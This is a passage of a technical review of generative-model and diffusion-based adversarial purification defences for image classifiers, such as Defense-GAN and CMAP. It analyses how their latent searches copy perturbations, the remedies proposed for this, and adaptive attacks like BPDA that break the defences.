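This reasoning suggests that the detector would not benefit from long searches with a generator whose latent vector is as large as the image. If the generator's range contains practically every image, u⊥ is close to zero even for attacked images, and both errors shrink towards zero. The error might still fall at different speeds for clean and attacked images, but Samangouei and colleagues did not test this, and their generator had a short latent vector.

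### CMAP without its latent penalty

Zhang and colleagues also ran CMAP's search on CIFAR-10 without the penalty on the latent vectors. As the number of steps increased, robust accuracy rose to a peak and then dropped markedly, most of all under the ℓ∞ attack. With the penalty at its usual weight, robust accuracy stayed stable.

A weak penalty has a similar but milder effect. As with Defense-GAN, freer optimisation raises accuracy on clean images but lowers it on attacked ones. Cutting the penalty to a fifth of its usual weight lowered robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 74.6 to 65.1 percent and raised standard accuracy from 88.7 to 91.5 percent. Under the ℓ2 attack, robust accuracy fell by only 2 points, about as much as it varies between runs.

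The ℓ∞ curve probably drops more because the ℓ∞ bound allows a larger total perturbation. At full strength, an ℓ∞ perturbation has about twelve times as much energy as an ℓ2 one. If the search copies the same fraction of both, the ℓ∞ attack leaves a much larger perturbation in the reconstruction.

While robust accuracy dropped, the mean and standard deviation of the latent vectors drifted far from their training values of 0 and 80. Zhang and colleagues support this observation with a theorem. They assume that clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction. They then trace the deterministic path from image to noise and conclude that an attacked image's latent vector is shifted from the clean image's.

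Their derivation treats the movement at each step of the path as a fresh random draw, although a deterministic path has no randomness. On the exact path, δ shifts the latent vector by about ‖δ‖/σ latent standard deviations, as in the Gaussian case of the previous section.

This shift is never zero, which supports their conclusion that the two latent vectors differ. But the latent vector of an attacked image need not look unusual. With σ = 0.25 and a full ℓ∞ perturbation, whose ℓ2 norm is 1.74, the latent vector moves by about 7 standard deviations, while a typical random draw in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55 standard deviations. Unless the shift lines up with the draw, the total length grows by less than 1 percent.

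A large drift is easier to explain if the perturbation lies along directions in which natural images hardly vary. If the standard deviation along δ were 0.03, the same perturbation would move the latent vector by 58 standard deviations and make it about 45 percent longer. The observed drift suggests that the unconstrained search was reproducing details that are very improbable under the generator. These could include natural noise in the photographs as well as the attack, which would be consistent with the higher standard accuracy under a weak penalty. Comparing the drift for x and x + δ from the same starting vectors would show how much of the drift the attack causes.

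### The same pattern with ordinary noise

This is a known problem in image restoration, where researchers adjust a network to make its output match a noisy picture. If the optimisation runs long enough, the output reproduces the noise too.

The deep image prior, a well-studied case, uses a network that starts with random weights and no training images. It keeps the network's input fixed and adjusts the weights until the output matches a single damaged picture. Even this network produces a recognisable picture before it reproduces the noise. The usual explanation, summarised by Wang and colleagues, who developed the diffusion-based method DMPlug, is that the network learns coarse patterns much faster than fine ones, and natural images consist mostly of coarse patterns. The early output therefore contains most of the picture but only the coarse part of the noise, and the fine part appears later.

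The number of steps until the noise appears depends on the optimiser. *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with a method that uses momentum. Both eventually fitted the noise, but gradient descent did so later because it converges more slowly. After 50,000 steps the reconstruction had severely overfitted, although the search was still far from the stopping point the paper's theory recommends.

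Wang and colleagues found the same behaviour when they searched for the starting noise of a frozen diffusion model. The search matched a clean photograph much faster than it matched random noise, so the model resists noise to some degree. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to a photograph and used the result as the target. The reconstruction moved closer to the clean photograph at first, then got worse as it fitted the noise. They call this "early-learning-then-overfitting" and write that nobody had reported it for diffusion models before.

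To find out why, they split the reconstruction into five frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and tracked the relative error in each. The error fell much faster in the coarsest band than in the others. This matches the linear example if coarse patterns correspond to large singular values.

The search also fitted the coarsest band first when L-BFGS replaced Adam, which is somewhat surprising. An optimiser that uses the exact curvature of the loss would solve the linear example in one step, fitting every direction at once, including the perturbation. L-BFGS only estimates the curvature from recent gradients, and this estimate evidently did not remove the difference in speed. Still, a defender who changes the optimiser to save time may also make the overfitting start sooner.

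Later work reports the same problem in other restoration methods. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* notes that the measured error can keep falling while the picture gets worse. *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver* (2025) describes a high risk of overfitting when only one noisy measurement is available, and finds the risk greater near the end of denoising than at the beginning. This is plausible because the last steps settle the fine details.

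Matching the input closely can become a disadvantage, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared methods for removing blur from photographs of faces. They tested the methods with very little noise, then with two higher levels of Gaussian noise. DPS takes a gradient step towards the input between denoising steps, while ReSample runs a longer optimisation to match the input more fully. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, and higher is better.

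| Method | Very little noise | More noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 24.6 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| ReSample | 28.5 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| DMPlug | 31.6 | 27.6 | 26.6 |

ReSample scores 4 decibels above DPS at the lowest noise level and 3 below it at the highest. *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* likewise reports that ReSample overfitted the noise when run for the recommended number of optimisation steps, and reduces that number to 50 on pixels and 25 on latent vectors. DMPlug stays ahead at every noise level, but its scores at the two higher levels come from the best step of each run, and identifying that step requires the clean picture.

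Large general-purpose models probably have the same weakness, because they can reproduce so much. In *Saving Foundation Flow-Matching Priors for Inverse Problems*, the better of two search methods matched 1,000 high-resolution photographs to 37.9 decibels, a typical error of about 3 steps out of 255. If a search came equally close to an image with a perturbation of 8 steps per value, its result would have to contain at least 60 percent of the perturbation.

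### Where adversarial noise differs

In image restoration, a little leftover noise does little harm. In purification it can be enough to change the label.

If an attack on a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size shifts the score by five times the amount needed to change the label, a copy of the perturbation at a fifth of its strength is enough to change it. If the original changed every value by 8 steps out of 255, the copy changes each by 1.6 steps. With no other errors, the reconstruction would have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 44 decibels relative to the clean image, which is excellent for image restoration.

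Random noise is much less harmful to such a classifier because its effects on the score mostly cancel. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, noise with random signs typically shifts the score by about 1/55 as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same size. The adversarial perturbation at about 2 percent of its strength would therefore shift the score as much as the random noise at full strength.

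The best moment to stop for image quality may therefore be too late for classification. The best fraction in the linear example, p²/(p² + q²), balances missing picture against copied noise only by size, not by their effect on the classifier. The classifier may still label an image correctly when a texture is missing, but mislabel it when a faint pattern remains along the directions to which it is most sensitive.

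Early stopping also depends on the noise being mostly fine-grained or spread over many weak directions. Random noise has that property, but an adversarial perturbation may not, because its direction depends on the classifier. The search fits any part of the perturbation that lies along the generator's strong directions at the same time as the image. Even at Defense-GAN's best step count on digits, accuracy under attack was more than 5 points below standard accuracy. Fitting this part of the perturbation could explain some of that gap, though an attack of size 0.3 also makes some digits harder to match correctly.

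A test by Zhang and colleagues shows that a method can preserve pictures very well and still let an attack through. They used DiffBIR, a diffusion-based method for restoring pictures with unknown damage, as a purifier on CIFAR-10. Its standard accuracy was 94.2 percent, well above CMAP's 88.7. Under the ℓ∞ version of PGD with EOT, its accuracy was only 23.4 percent, compared with 74.6 for CMAP. Under the smaller ℓ2 perturbations it reached 81.0 percent, so it does not fail against every attack. DiffBIR does not search a latent space, so the test provides no evidence about step counts.

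Restoration researchers can often tell roughly when a search begins to fit noise, because they know how much noise to expect. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on m measured values has a typical norm of σ√m. *FANO* (2026), a diffusion-based restoration method, treats an error below this level as a sign that the search is fitting the noise.

The same sign would be of little use in CMAP. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has a norm of at most 1.74. CMAP's reconstructions typically lie about 5.6 from the clean images, and therefore at least 3.8 from the attacked ones. This error is much larger than the perturbation, yet the attack still lowers accuracy by 14 points. Most of the error comes from parts of the picture that the search has missed or smoothed away, so it can easily stay large even after the search has copied part of δ.

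## Ways to keep the search from fitting the perturbation

A defender can stop the search early, restrict the latent vectors, or change what the search matches. Each remedy relies on an assumption about the perturbation that is known to fail in some cases.

### Stopping early

Defense-GAN and CMAP both fix the number of steps in advance, and Samangouei and colleagues warned that this is hard to do well without knowing the attack. The best number probably also depends on the picture. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in purifiers like DiffPure, which add the same amount of noise to every image even though the best amount varies and cleaner images should need less. In a latent search, the number of steps needed to recover a detailed picture may be enough to copy the perturbation on a plain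 one.

*Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022) handles small perturbations with JPEG compression and flipping. For large ones, it reconstructs the image with a network that it stops early. This only helps if the defender can tell how large the perturbation is.

Stopping at a known noise level, as in image restoration, works only if the defender knows the size of the attack. Suppose a defender knows that an attacker has changed every pixel of a handwritten digit by 0.3. A perfect reconstruction of the clean digit would have a squared error of 0.09 per pixel relative to the attacked one, so the search can stop at about that level. But if the attacker changed each pixel by only 0.1, a perfect reconstruction would have an error of 0.01. A search that stopped at 0.09 could then return a poor likeness of the digit, with pixels that typically differ from the clean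 ones by about 0.28. If the digit was not attacked, the search should continue for as long as the match improves. The rule also doesn't work for CMAP, because its own errors are larger than the perturbation.

Other rules use the course of the optimisation to estimate when to stop. Researchers developed them for the deep image prior, an untrained network that learns a single picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020) shows images from a deep image prior run on a fake photograph with an FGSM perturbation. With more steps, the images get sharper and the perturbation becomes more visible along with the detail.

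DIPDefend, a defence based on the deep image prior, looks for a turning point in the reconstruction error. It assumes that the distance to the attacked image shrinks quickly while the network learns the picture and more slowly once it starts learning the perturbation. To find the turning point, it computes the peak signal-to-noise ratio between each reconstruction and the attacked image, smooths the curve, and takes its peak. However, the curve measures closeness to the attacked image, so copying the perturbation raises it. In the linear example of the previous section, the curve would flatten but never peak. Any peak must come from irregularities in the optimisation or from the smoothing.

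Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, report that DIPDefend may also stop after the label has become wrong when an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Such attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, leave the attacked image just across the classifier's decision boundary. The reconstructions change smoothly near that boundary, so the error curve has no clear turning point.

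The method of Ding and colleagues classifies the reconstruction after every step and looks for consecutive images with different labels, ignoring a warm-up period and any image whose SSIM with the input is too low. It mixes the two images in each pair in different proportions until the classifier gives both labels nearly equal scores, which locates a point on the decision boundary. It then moves the mixed image a small distance away from the attacked input and combines several such images to average out some of the reconstruction errors. Ding and colleagues report better results than earlier reconstruction defences, including against attackers who know about the defence.

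Moving away from the input makes sense if the input has the wrong label. For a clean picture, the last change of label would normally be from a wrong label to the right one, and moving away from the input would undo it. The defender therefore needs another way to recognise clean pictures.

A defender could apply the same idea to a latent search by classifying G(z) after every step. The labels might be harder to interpret, though, because a trained generator can produce sharp pictures of the wrong animal early in the search, so the label may change several times for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

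### Penalising large latent vectors

A penalty on the length of z limits how much the search copies even if it runs forever. In the linear example, where a direction has singular value s, input b and latent coordinate c, the search now minimises

½(sc − b)² + ½λc²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = sb/(s² + λ), so the output is

sc = s²/(s² + λ) · b.

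A search that starts from c = 0 with small steps approaches this value from below and never passes it. The table shows the fraction of the input that the search reproduces with and without a penalty, again with a step size of 0.5.

| Singular value s | 100 steps, no penalty | 1,000 steps, no penalty | Penalty of 0.02, no step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 100% | 82% |
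| 0.1 | 39% | 99% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 4% | 36% | 4% |

The penalty has about the same effect on the weakest direction as stopping after 100 steps, and running the search for another 900 steps does no further harm. It loses more of the picture along the direction with s = 0.3, though, keeping 82 percent instead of 99. Stopping early separates strong from weak directions more sharply, if the defender stops at the right time.

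In the linear case, this penalty is optimal for random noise. If the latent numbers have variance 1, the picture has variance s² along each direction. If the noise has variance λ along every direction, the best fraction to reproduce, p²/(p² + q²) in the earlier notation, is s²/(s² + λ), which is the fraction the penalty gives.

The penalty removes little of the perturbation if an attacker confines it to directions with large s instead of spreading it evenly. A perturbation of 8/255 per value corresponds to λ ≈ 0.001. With that penalty, the search reproduces only about half of the input along a direction with s = 0.03, but 99 percent along one with s = 0.3. A larger λ would remove more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, as Asim and colleagues found when they tuned the same kind of penalty to remove Gaussian noise from faces.

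The penalty also pulls z towards zero, which is a problem when z has many dimensions. A random vector of 3,072 standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a length near 55, so the most probable single vector, zero, is very unlike the vectors the generator trained on. CMAP avoids this problem by constraining several vectors together.

### CMAP's constraint

Zhang and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of each latent number across CMAP's K latent vectors and compare them with the training values of 0 and 80:

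L_d = ‖mean(z₁, ..., z_K) − 0‖² + ‖sd(z₁, ..., z_K) − 80‖².

They add β·L_d to the loss that compares the reconstructions with the input. They describe L_d as a mean squared error, so the calculations below use its average over the latent numbers.

CMAP's stated reason for the constraint is to keep the vectors in the region where the generator produces clean images. According to the formula, the second term also prevents the K vectors from all collapsing onto one exact copy of the input. If they did, their standard deviation would be 0, and each latent number would add 80² = 6,400 to the penalty. Their mean would be the shared vector, whose numbers are typically about 80 in size, so it would add roughly another 6,400. With CMAP's β of 0.0005, the total penalty would be about 6.4. Judging by the measured quality of CMAP's reconstructions, going from a typical reconstruction to an exact copy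 would lower the matching loss by only about 0.4.

The linear case shows what happens instead. Suppose that the matching loss is squared error, and that each latent number, in units of 80, moves the image by s along its own direction. If λ is the relative weight of the constraint, then

average of the K outputs = s²/(s² + λ) · b,

standard deviation of the K outputs = sλ/(s² + λ).

The average of the K reconstructions contains the same fraction of the input as with a penalty on length, so the constraint has the same weakness as that simpler penalty. Along strong directions, the average still contains most of the perturbation. The K reconstructions stay scattered around the average, whereas a penalty on length would lead them all to the same image.

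The constraint is more restrictive when there are fewer vectors. With K = 2, two numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 80 have to be 80 and −80, so one vector must be the negative of the other and every entry has magnitude 80. With K = 10, the two conditions leave eight of every ten numbers free. This may be another reason for CMAP's poor results with two vectors.

| K | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
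|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 87.3 | 73.7 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 88.7 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 20 | 89.3 | 73.4 | 83.5 |

Zhang and colleagues expect a larger K to reinforce the constraint, because it gives better estimates of the mean and spread. By the counting argument, however, a larger K leaves each vector freer. The slight fall in robust accuracy at K = 20 would fit the counting argument, but it is smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting β to correct the fall.

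### How strong the constraint should be

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.5 | 65.1 | 82.0 |
| 0.0002 | 90.9 | 69.3 | 83.0 |
| 0.0005 | 88.7 | 74.6 | 84.0 |
| 0.001 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| 0.002 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

Up to 0.0005, the defence gains much more ℓ∞ robust accuracy than it loses in standard accuracy, which is worthwhile if the robust figures hold up against attacks designed for the constraint. Beyond that, every column falls, although the gap between standard and ℓ∞ robust accuracy keeps narrowing, from 26 points at the weakest setting to under 10 at the strongest. A stronger constraint keeps reducing the attack's effect, but eventually it removes too much of the picture to improve robust accuracy.

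The constraint makes the number of steps less critical, but the defender now has to choose β, so the difficulty that Samangouei and colleagues described has partly moved from one choice to the other. Zhang and colleagues chose β using accuracy under the same attacks that they report, and they set it five times lower on ImageNet-100.

The CMAP results do suggest that a single choice of β can work over a range of attack sizes. With the ℓ∞ bound doubled to 16/255 and every method's settings unchanged, CMAP had 64.5 percent robust accuracy, while the best of three diffusion purifiers had 21.1 percent.

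### Voting over several reconstructions

To measure how much CMAP's vote over K reconstructions helps, Zhang and colleagues compared it with using the label of one randomly chosen reconstruction.

| Dataset and test | One reconstruction | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 83.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with EOT | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 58.7 | 61.5 |
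| ImageNet-100, PGD with EOT | 38.2 | 39.3 |

Voting helps only if the reconstructions fail in different ways, so it cannot remove any part of the perturbation that most of them share. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since voting raises standard accuracy by 5.7 points and accuracy under PGD by 4.7. PGD therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as it did without voting.

Even on clean images, the reconstructions often fail on the same pictures. If each of ten reconstructions had an independent 83 percent chance of receiving the right label, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 88.7 percent.

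### The theory behind the constraint

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on the shift between clean and attacked latent vectors treats the path from image to noise as random. For Gaussian data with mean m and variance σ² in every direction, the deterministic path has an exact solution. If t is the noise level, the path follows

dx/dt = t · (x − m)/(σ² + t²).

The distance from the mean therefore grows in proportion to √(σ² + t²), and at the final noise level T,

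x(T) − m = √(1 + T²/σ²) · (x(0) − m).

Subtracting the solutions for x and x + δ gives a latent shift of

δ · √(1 + T²/σ²).

With T = 80 and σ = 0.25, this multiplies the perturbation by 320, so a change of 8/255 in one value becomes a shift of 10 in the latent vector. The latent numbers have a standard deviation of √(σ² + T²), or about 80, so the shift is only an eighth of a standard deviation, which is the δ/σ of the previous section. For comparison, the mean of ten randomly drawn latent numbers typically differs from 0 by about 25.

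Matching the mean and spread can easily miss such a shift. In the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Yuezhang and Wei measured, the perturbation was about 0.02 per value. If all K vectors moved by the corresponding latent shift, each number would change by about 6, and β·L_d would rise by about 0.02. Copying the perturbation could lower CMAP's matching loss by up to 0.09, by the earlier estimate for its absolute error and SSIM terms, so the search would still gain by copying it.

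The result is different if photographs hardly vary along the perturbation. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the shift is 52 per latent number and the penalty rises by about 1.35, far more than the search could gain. The rise in the penalty equals the gain at a standard deviation of about 0.12. These are rough figures for an idealised model, but they indicate that the constraint heavily penalises copying improbable details and does little against a perturbation that resembles ordinary variation between photographs.

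The published theorem gives a different shift. When Zhang and colleagues turn the path around to run from image to noise, they also reverse the sign of the movement, so their path contracts the image towards the mean instead of expanding it into noise. They also follow it only up to t = 1, not 80. The resulting shift is

(½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) − 1) · δ,

which can be zero. They state that this happens only when σ² = 1/99 and dismiss the case as very unlikely, because natural images have larger and more diverse variances. But 1/99 is the solution for a base-10 logarithm. With the natural logarithm in their formula, the shift vanishes when 1 + 1/σ² = e², or σ² ≈ 0.157. That is a standard deviation of about 0.40, which is not unusual for pixel values that run from −1 to 1. The mistake does not affect their general conclusion that the latent vectors differ, because the exact shift is zero only if δ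 is.

A second result, their Proposition 1, is meant to show that CMAP's loss also controls the distance to the clean image. Leaving out the penalty, which appears on both sides, it states that

average of ‖G(zₖ) − x‖₁ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ + α + L_a,

where L_a is the matching loss and α the weight of SSIM. This follows from the triangle inequality and is true for any latent vectors. In particular, it is true when every reconstruction equals the attacked image. The left side is then ‖δ‖₁. On the right, L_a reaches its minimum of −α, which leaves ‖δ‖₁ as well.

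An exact copy of the attacked image therefore gives the bound its lowest possible value. A perfect reconstruction of the clean image makes the distance on the left zero but gives a higher value on the right, 2‖δ‖₁ + α(1 − SSIM(x, x + δ)). Minimising the bound thus gives no reason to expect the search to end at the clean image rather than the attacked one, and any tendency to do so has to come from the generator and the penalty.

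### Changing what the search tries to match

The remedies so far keep the attacked image as the search's target. The simplest alternative is to clean that image first. Zhang and colleagues ran DiffPure before CMAP on CIFAR-10, so that the search matched a partly purified image. Standard accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.3 percent, and accuracy under ℓ2 AutoAttack rose from 83.4 to 88.5 percent. Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD with EOT stayed about the same, going from 84.0 to 83.6 percent. They did not report the combination's accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, the attack under which a weaker constraint had reduced CMAP's accuracy the most.

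Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, keep the attacked image but change the assumption about how it differs from the clean one. Their method, AAOpt, adjusts the pixels of an image x′ directly, with no latent vector, to minimise

−log p(x′) − λ · log p_pert(x′ − u).

The first term uses a diffusion model to make x′ a probable photograph. The second uses another model to test whether the residual, the difference between x′ and the input u, looks like an adversarial perturbation.

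Squared error is the special case in which p_pert is a Gaussian centred on zero. The most probable residual is then zero, so the second term is optimal when x′ is an exact copy of the input. A model trained on real attacks should assign low probability to a zero residual, because attacks usually change most of the pixels. Copying the attacked image would then no longer optimize the second term.

The defender generates attacks and trains this second model, a diffusion network, on their perturbations. At each purification step, AAOpt adds noise to the current residual, and the network predicts that noise. The prediction error indicates how to change x′ so that the residual looks more like an attack. The method therefore depends on the attacks used in training. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, points out this limitation.

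TARO can drop the comparison with the input altogether. It starts from the attacked image, adds a little noise to one copy and more noise to another, and denoises both. The copy with less noise keeps finer details but also more of the perturbation. TARO combines them into a new target,

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse),

moves the image towards it, and repeats. The input affects the result only as the starting point. An attack model like AAOpt's is optional, and so is a penalty on disagreement between the two denoised copies.

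The table gives CIFAR-10 results at the usual bounds, under a 20-step PGD attack with EOT that approximates the gradient through the purifier. CMAP was tested against a 200-step version, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAOpt | 91.5 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| TARO | 93.4 | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| TARO with attack model | 92.6 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
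| TARO with disagreement penalty | 92.8 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

The attack model adds 19 points under the ℓ2 attack and nothing under the ℓ∞ attack. The disagreement penalty gives about the same benefit without training on attacks. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, adding the attack model to TARO lowered ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 72.3 to 67.3 percent, so a model of the perturbation does not always help.

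TARO also needs tuning, and Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that the defender must choose γ for each threat model. Without the disagreement penalty, the best γ was 1.5 under the ℓ∞ attack and 2 under the ℓ2 attack. Raising γ to 3 restored so much fine detail that ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell to 55.8 percent, although standard accuracy was still 91.5 percent.

A different target comes from work on protecting image generators from perturbations meant to spoil the training of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on particular photographs. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion*, observed that images with these perturbations change a great deal when a deterministic diffusion sampler runs backwards from the image to noise and then forwards again. After this round trip, the average error was 0.004 for clean images and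 between 0.034 and 0.669 for images attacked in three ways.

Their method, UDAP, encodes the input u as a latent vector z with Stable Diffusion's own encoder and then adjusts z to minimise

‖D(F(B(z))) − u‖²,

where B runs the sampler backwards, F runs it forwards, and D decodes the result into an image. The search stops when the loss falls below a threshold, so images that already survive the round trip need little work. This makes the method about twice as fast. The purified image is D(z), without the round trip.

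The loss still compares the output with the attacked image, u. If the sampler were perfectly reversible, F would undo B, and the loss would reduce to ordinary squared error between D(z) and u. The protection must therefore come from errors in the round trip. The accompanying proof does not explain these errors because it treats the two runs as exact inverses, which would also return an attacked image unchanged.

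UDAP worked well against several of these attacks. A generator trained on photographs altered by one attack on the encoder failed to produce a detectable face 87 percent of the time. Purifying the photographs with UDAP before training lowered the failure rate to 14 percent, compared with 24 percent for DiffPure and 9 percent for unaltered photographs.

The same loss may not protect a classifier. The attacks in these experiments predictably disturb the round trip because they target the parts that carry it out, the encoder or the denoising network. A perturbation computed against a separate classifier may barely affect the round trip, and the search would then stop early with the perturbation still in place.

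An attacker can also aim for a low reconstruction error. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) tests this on a purifier that changes the input until an autoencoder reproduces it well. An attack designed to fool the classifier while keeping the autoencoder's error low partly succeeded. It concentrated its changes along the edges in the image, where they had little effect on the error.

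## Attacks made with knowledge of the search

An attacker who knows about the latent search can target the reconstruction as well as the classifier. To do this with PGD, the attacker has to compute how the reconstruction changes with the input, which takes a lot of computation because of the search. Several defences owed much of their reported accuracy to the amount of computation this attack requires.

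### Differentiating through the search

For an undefended classifier, one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A latent search puts L updates between the input u and the classifier. With squared error, each update is

zₗ₊₁ = zₗ − 2η J(zₗ)ᵀ (G(zₗ) − u).

Let Sₗ be the matrix that holds the rate at which each latent number, after l updates, changes with each pixel value of u. Differentiating the update gives

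Sₗ₊₁ = (I − ηHₗ) Sₗ + 2η J(zₗ)ᵀ,

where Hₗ holds the second derivatives of the matching loss with respect to z. They appear because each update already contains a first derivative. The last term is the direct effect of u as the target of the current update, and the first term carries forward its effect on earlier updates. S₀ is zero, because the search starts from a random draw that does not depend on u.

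Samangouei and colleagues argued that this protects Defense-GAN, since an attacker has to apply the chain rule L times with very large matrices. Software doesn't have to compute those matrices in full, because multiplying Hₗ by a vector takes only a few passes through the generator. But the attacker still has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every update, and repeat the calculation at each step of the attack.

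The gradient can also be unhelpful once the attacker has it. If I − ηHₗ multiplies effects along some direction by 0.97 at each update, only 0.2 percent of an early effect is left after 200 updates. This does little harm, because every later update uses u again. With a factor of 1.03, the early effect grows about 370-fold. This happens where the loss curves downward, for example on the ridge between two valleys, where a tiny change in u can make the search end at a different picture. The gradient is then huge but accurate only for tiny changes.

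In the linear example from the earlier sections, the output along each direction after L steps is a fraction f of the input, so its derivative with respect to the input is also f. The search therefore copies the same fraction f of a perturbation along that direction whether or not an attacker can compute the derivative.

### Why a hard gradient is not robustness

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before classification. Ordinary image files already store such multiples, so rounding doesn't change them, and attacked files still fool the classifier. But a very small change in the input no longer changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then cannot take a useful step, and the defence would score well against it.

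Athalye and colleagues named this problem obfuscated gradients. They developed a technique for each of three forms of it and used them to circumvent seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference. One technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defence normally but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. The replacement is often the identity, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. In the rounding example, this restores the attack completely. The identity may be a poor approximation of a long search, so a defence that withstands BPDA may not have been tested against a strong attack.

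### Defense-GAN's white-box results

Under a white-box FGSM attack, the digit classifier's accuracy was 0.988 with Defense-GAN and 0.217 without it. Under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, its accuracy was 0.989 with the defence. When the same classifier design had to identify gender from photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 0.965 to 0.926 under FGSM and to 0.821 under Carlini–Wagner.

The table compares digit results for white-box FGSM and black-box FGSM, in which the attacker uses a substitute classifier and ignores the search. All runs used 200 steps and ten starts.

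| Classifier | No attack or defence | Defended, black-box FGSM | Defended, white-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| B | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.956 |
| C | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.989 |
| D | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

A white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack cannot leave higher accuracy than the black-box one. The white-box attack tested here left higher accuracy for all four classifiers. The attacker therefore gained nothing from the gradients, and the accuracies near 0.99 show mainly that FGSM is a poor way to attack this defence. Samangouei and colleagues also gave the attacker the random starting vectors, which made little difference, so secret randomness does not explain the attack's failure.

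*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes another way to attack Defense-GAN, by training substitute models on the defence's responses. Querying the search was so slow that the experiment covered only 15 digits. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the defence in three consecutive runs.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower accuracy on digits from a claimed 96 percent to 55 percent. This was only a partial break, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the colleagues, later made fully breaking the defense an open challenge.

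### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), later revised to meet that challenge, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues avoided using the gradient of the search by looking for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs.

Suppose an attacker finds a latent vector ẑ for which G(ẑ) lies within the permitted distance of a clean image x, and the classifier mislabels G(ẑ). If the attacker submits G(ẑ), the matching loss is zero only for latent vectors that generate exactly that image, including ẑ. A perfect search therefore returns the image unchanged, and the classifier mislabels it. Finding such an image requires gradients only through the generator and the classifier, which are ordinary networks, so the attacker doesn't have to backpropagate through the many steps of the search.

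Jalal and colleagues first studied a more general problem, in which the attacker may choose both images. They considered a defence that rejects an input if it lies further than τ from its reconstruction. If x and x′ are at most ε apart and the defence accepts both, the triangle inequality puts their reconstructions within

2τ + ε

of each other. They therefore searched for pairs of latent vectors whose outputs are this close but receive very different classifications. The worst such pair limits how much any attack can change the defence's output, even when the search stops at a poor match.

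A pair of generated images may not resemble any real test image, however, so finding such a pair does not break Defense-GAN on real digits. To attack real digits, the researchers fixed a digit from the MNIST test set and searched for a single latent vector whose output was close to it but was misclassified. They also required the wrong label to persist under small random changes, because Defense-GAN may return a slightly different image from the one submitted.

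They kept each perturbation within the average size that Athalye and colleagues had reported, 0.005 per pixel. As written in their algorithm, this bound limits the total ℓ2 distance to about 4, while FGSM of size 0.3 can cause a distance of up to 8.4. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3 percent with the settings of Athalye and colleagues (20,000 steps and 20 starts) and to 5 percent with the original 200 steps and 10 starts.

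The two results show that stopping the search early gave almost no protection against this attack. The shorter search returned more varied reconstructions, but Jalal and colleagues accounted for this by adjusting the amount of random change for each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also treats Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

An imperfect search can still hinder an attacker. On faces, the bare classifier gave different gender labels to the two images in 57 percent of the pairs that met the distance limit. None of the pairs received different labels after passing through the complete defence, a result that Jalal and colleagues attribute to errors in the search. These pairs came from the general problem, without the allowance for random variation that Jalal and colleagues made on digits.

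The attack also requires a permitted distance at least as large as the representation error, because no output lies closer to x than that. This is less of an obstacle on digits, where researchers allow large perturbations. The small face generator that Bora and colleagues tested has such a large representation error that it would typically have no output within 8/255 of a clean photograph. The attacker would then need an image outside the generator's range whose nearest output gets the wrong label. A generator with as many latent numbers as pixel values may have outputs very close to x, well within the usual bounds.

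### Training on the pairs

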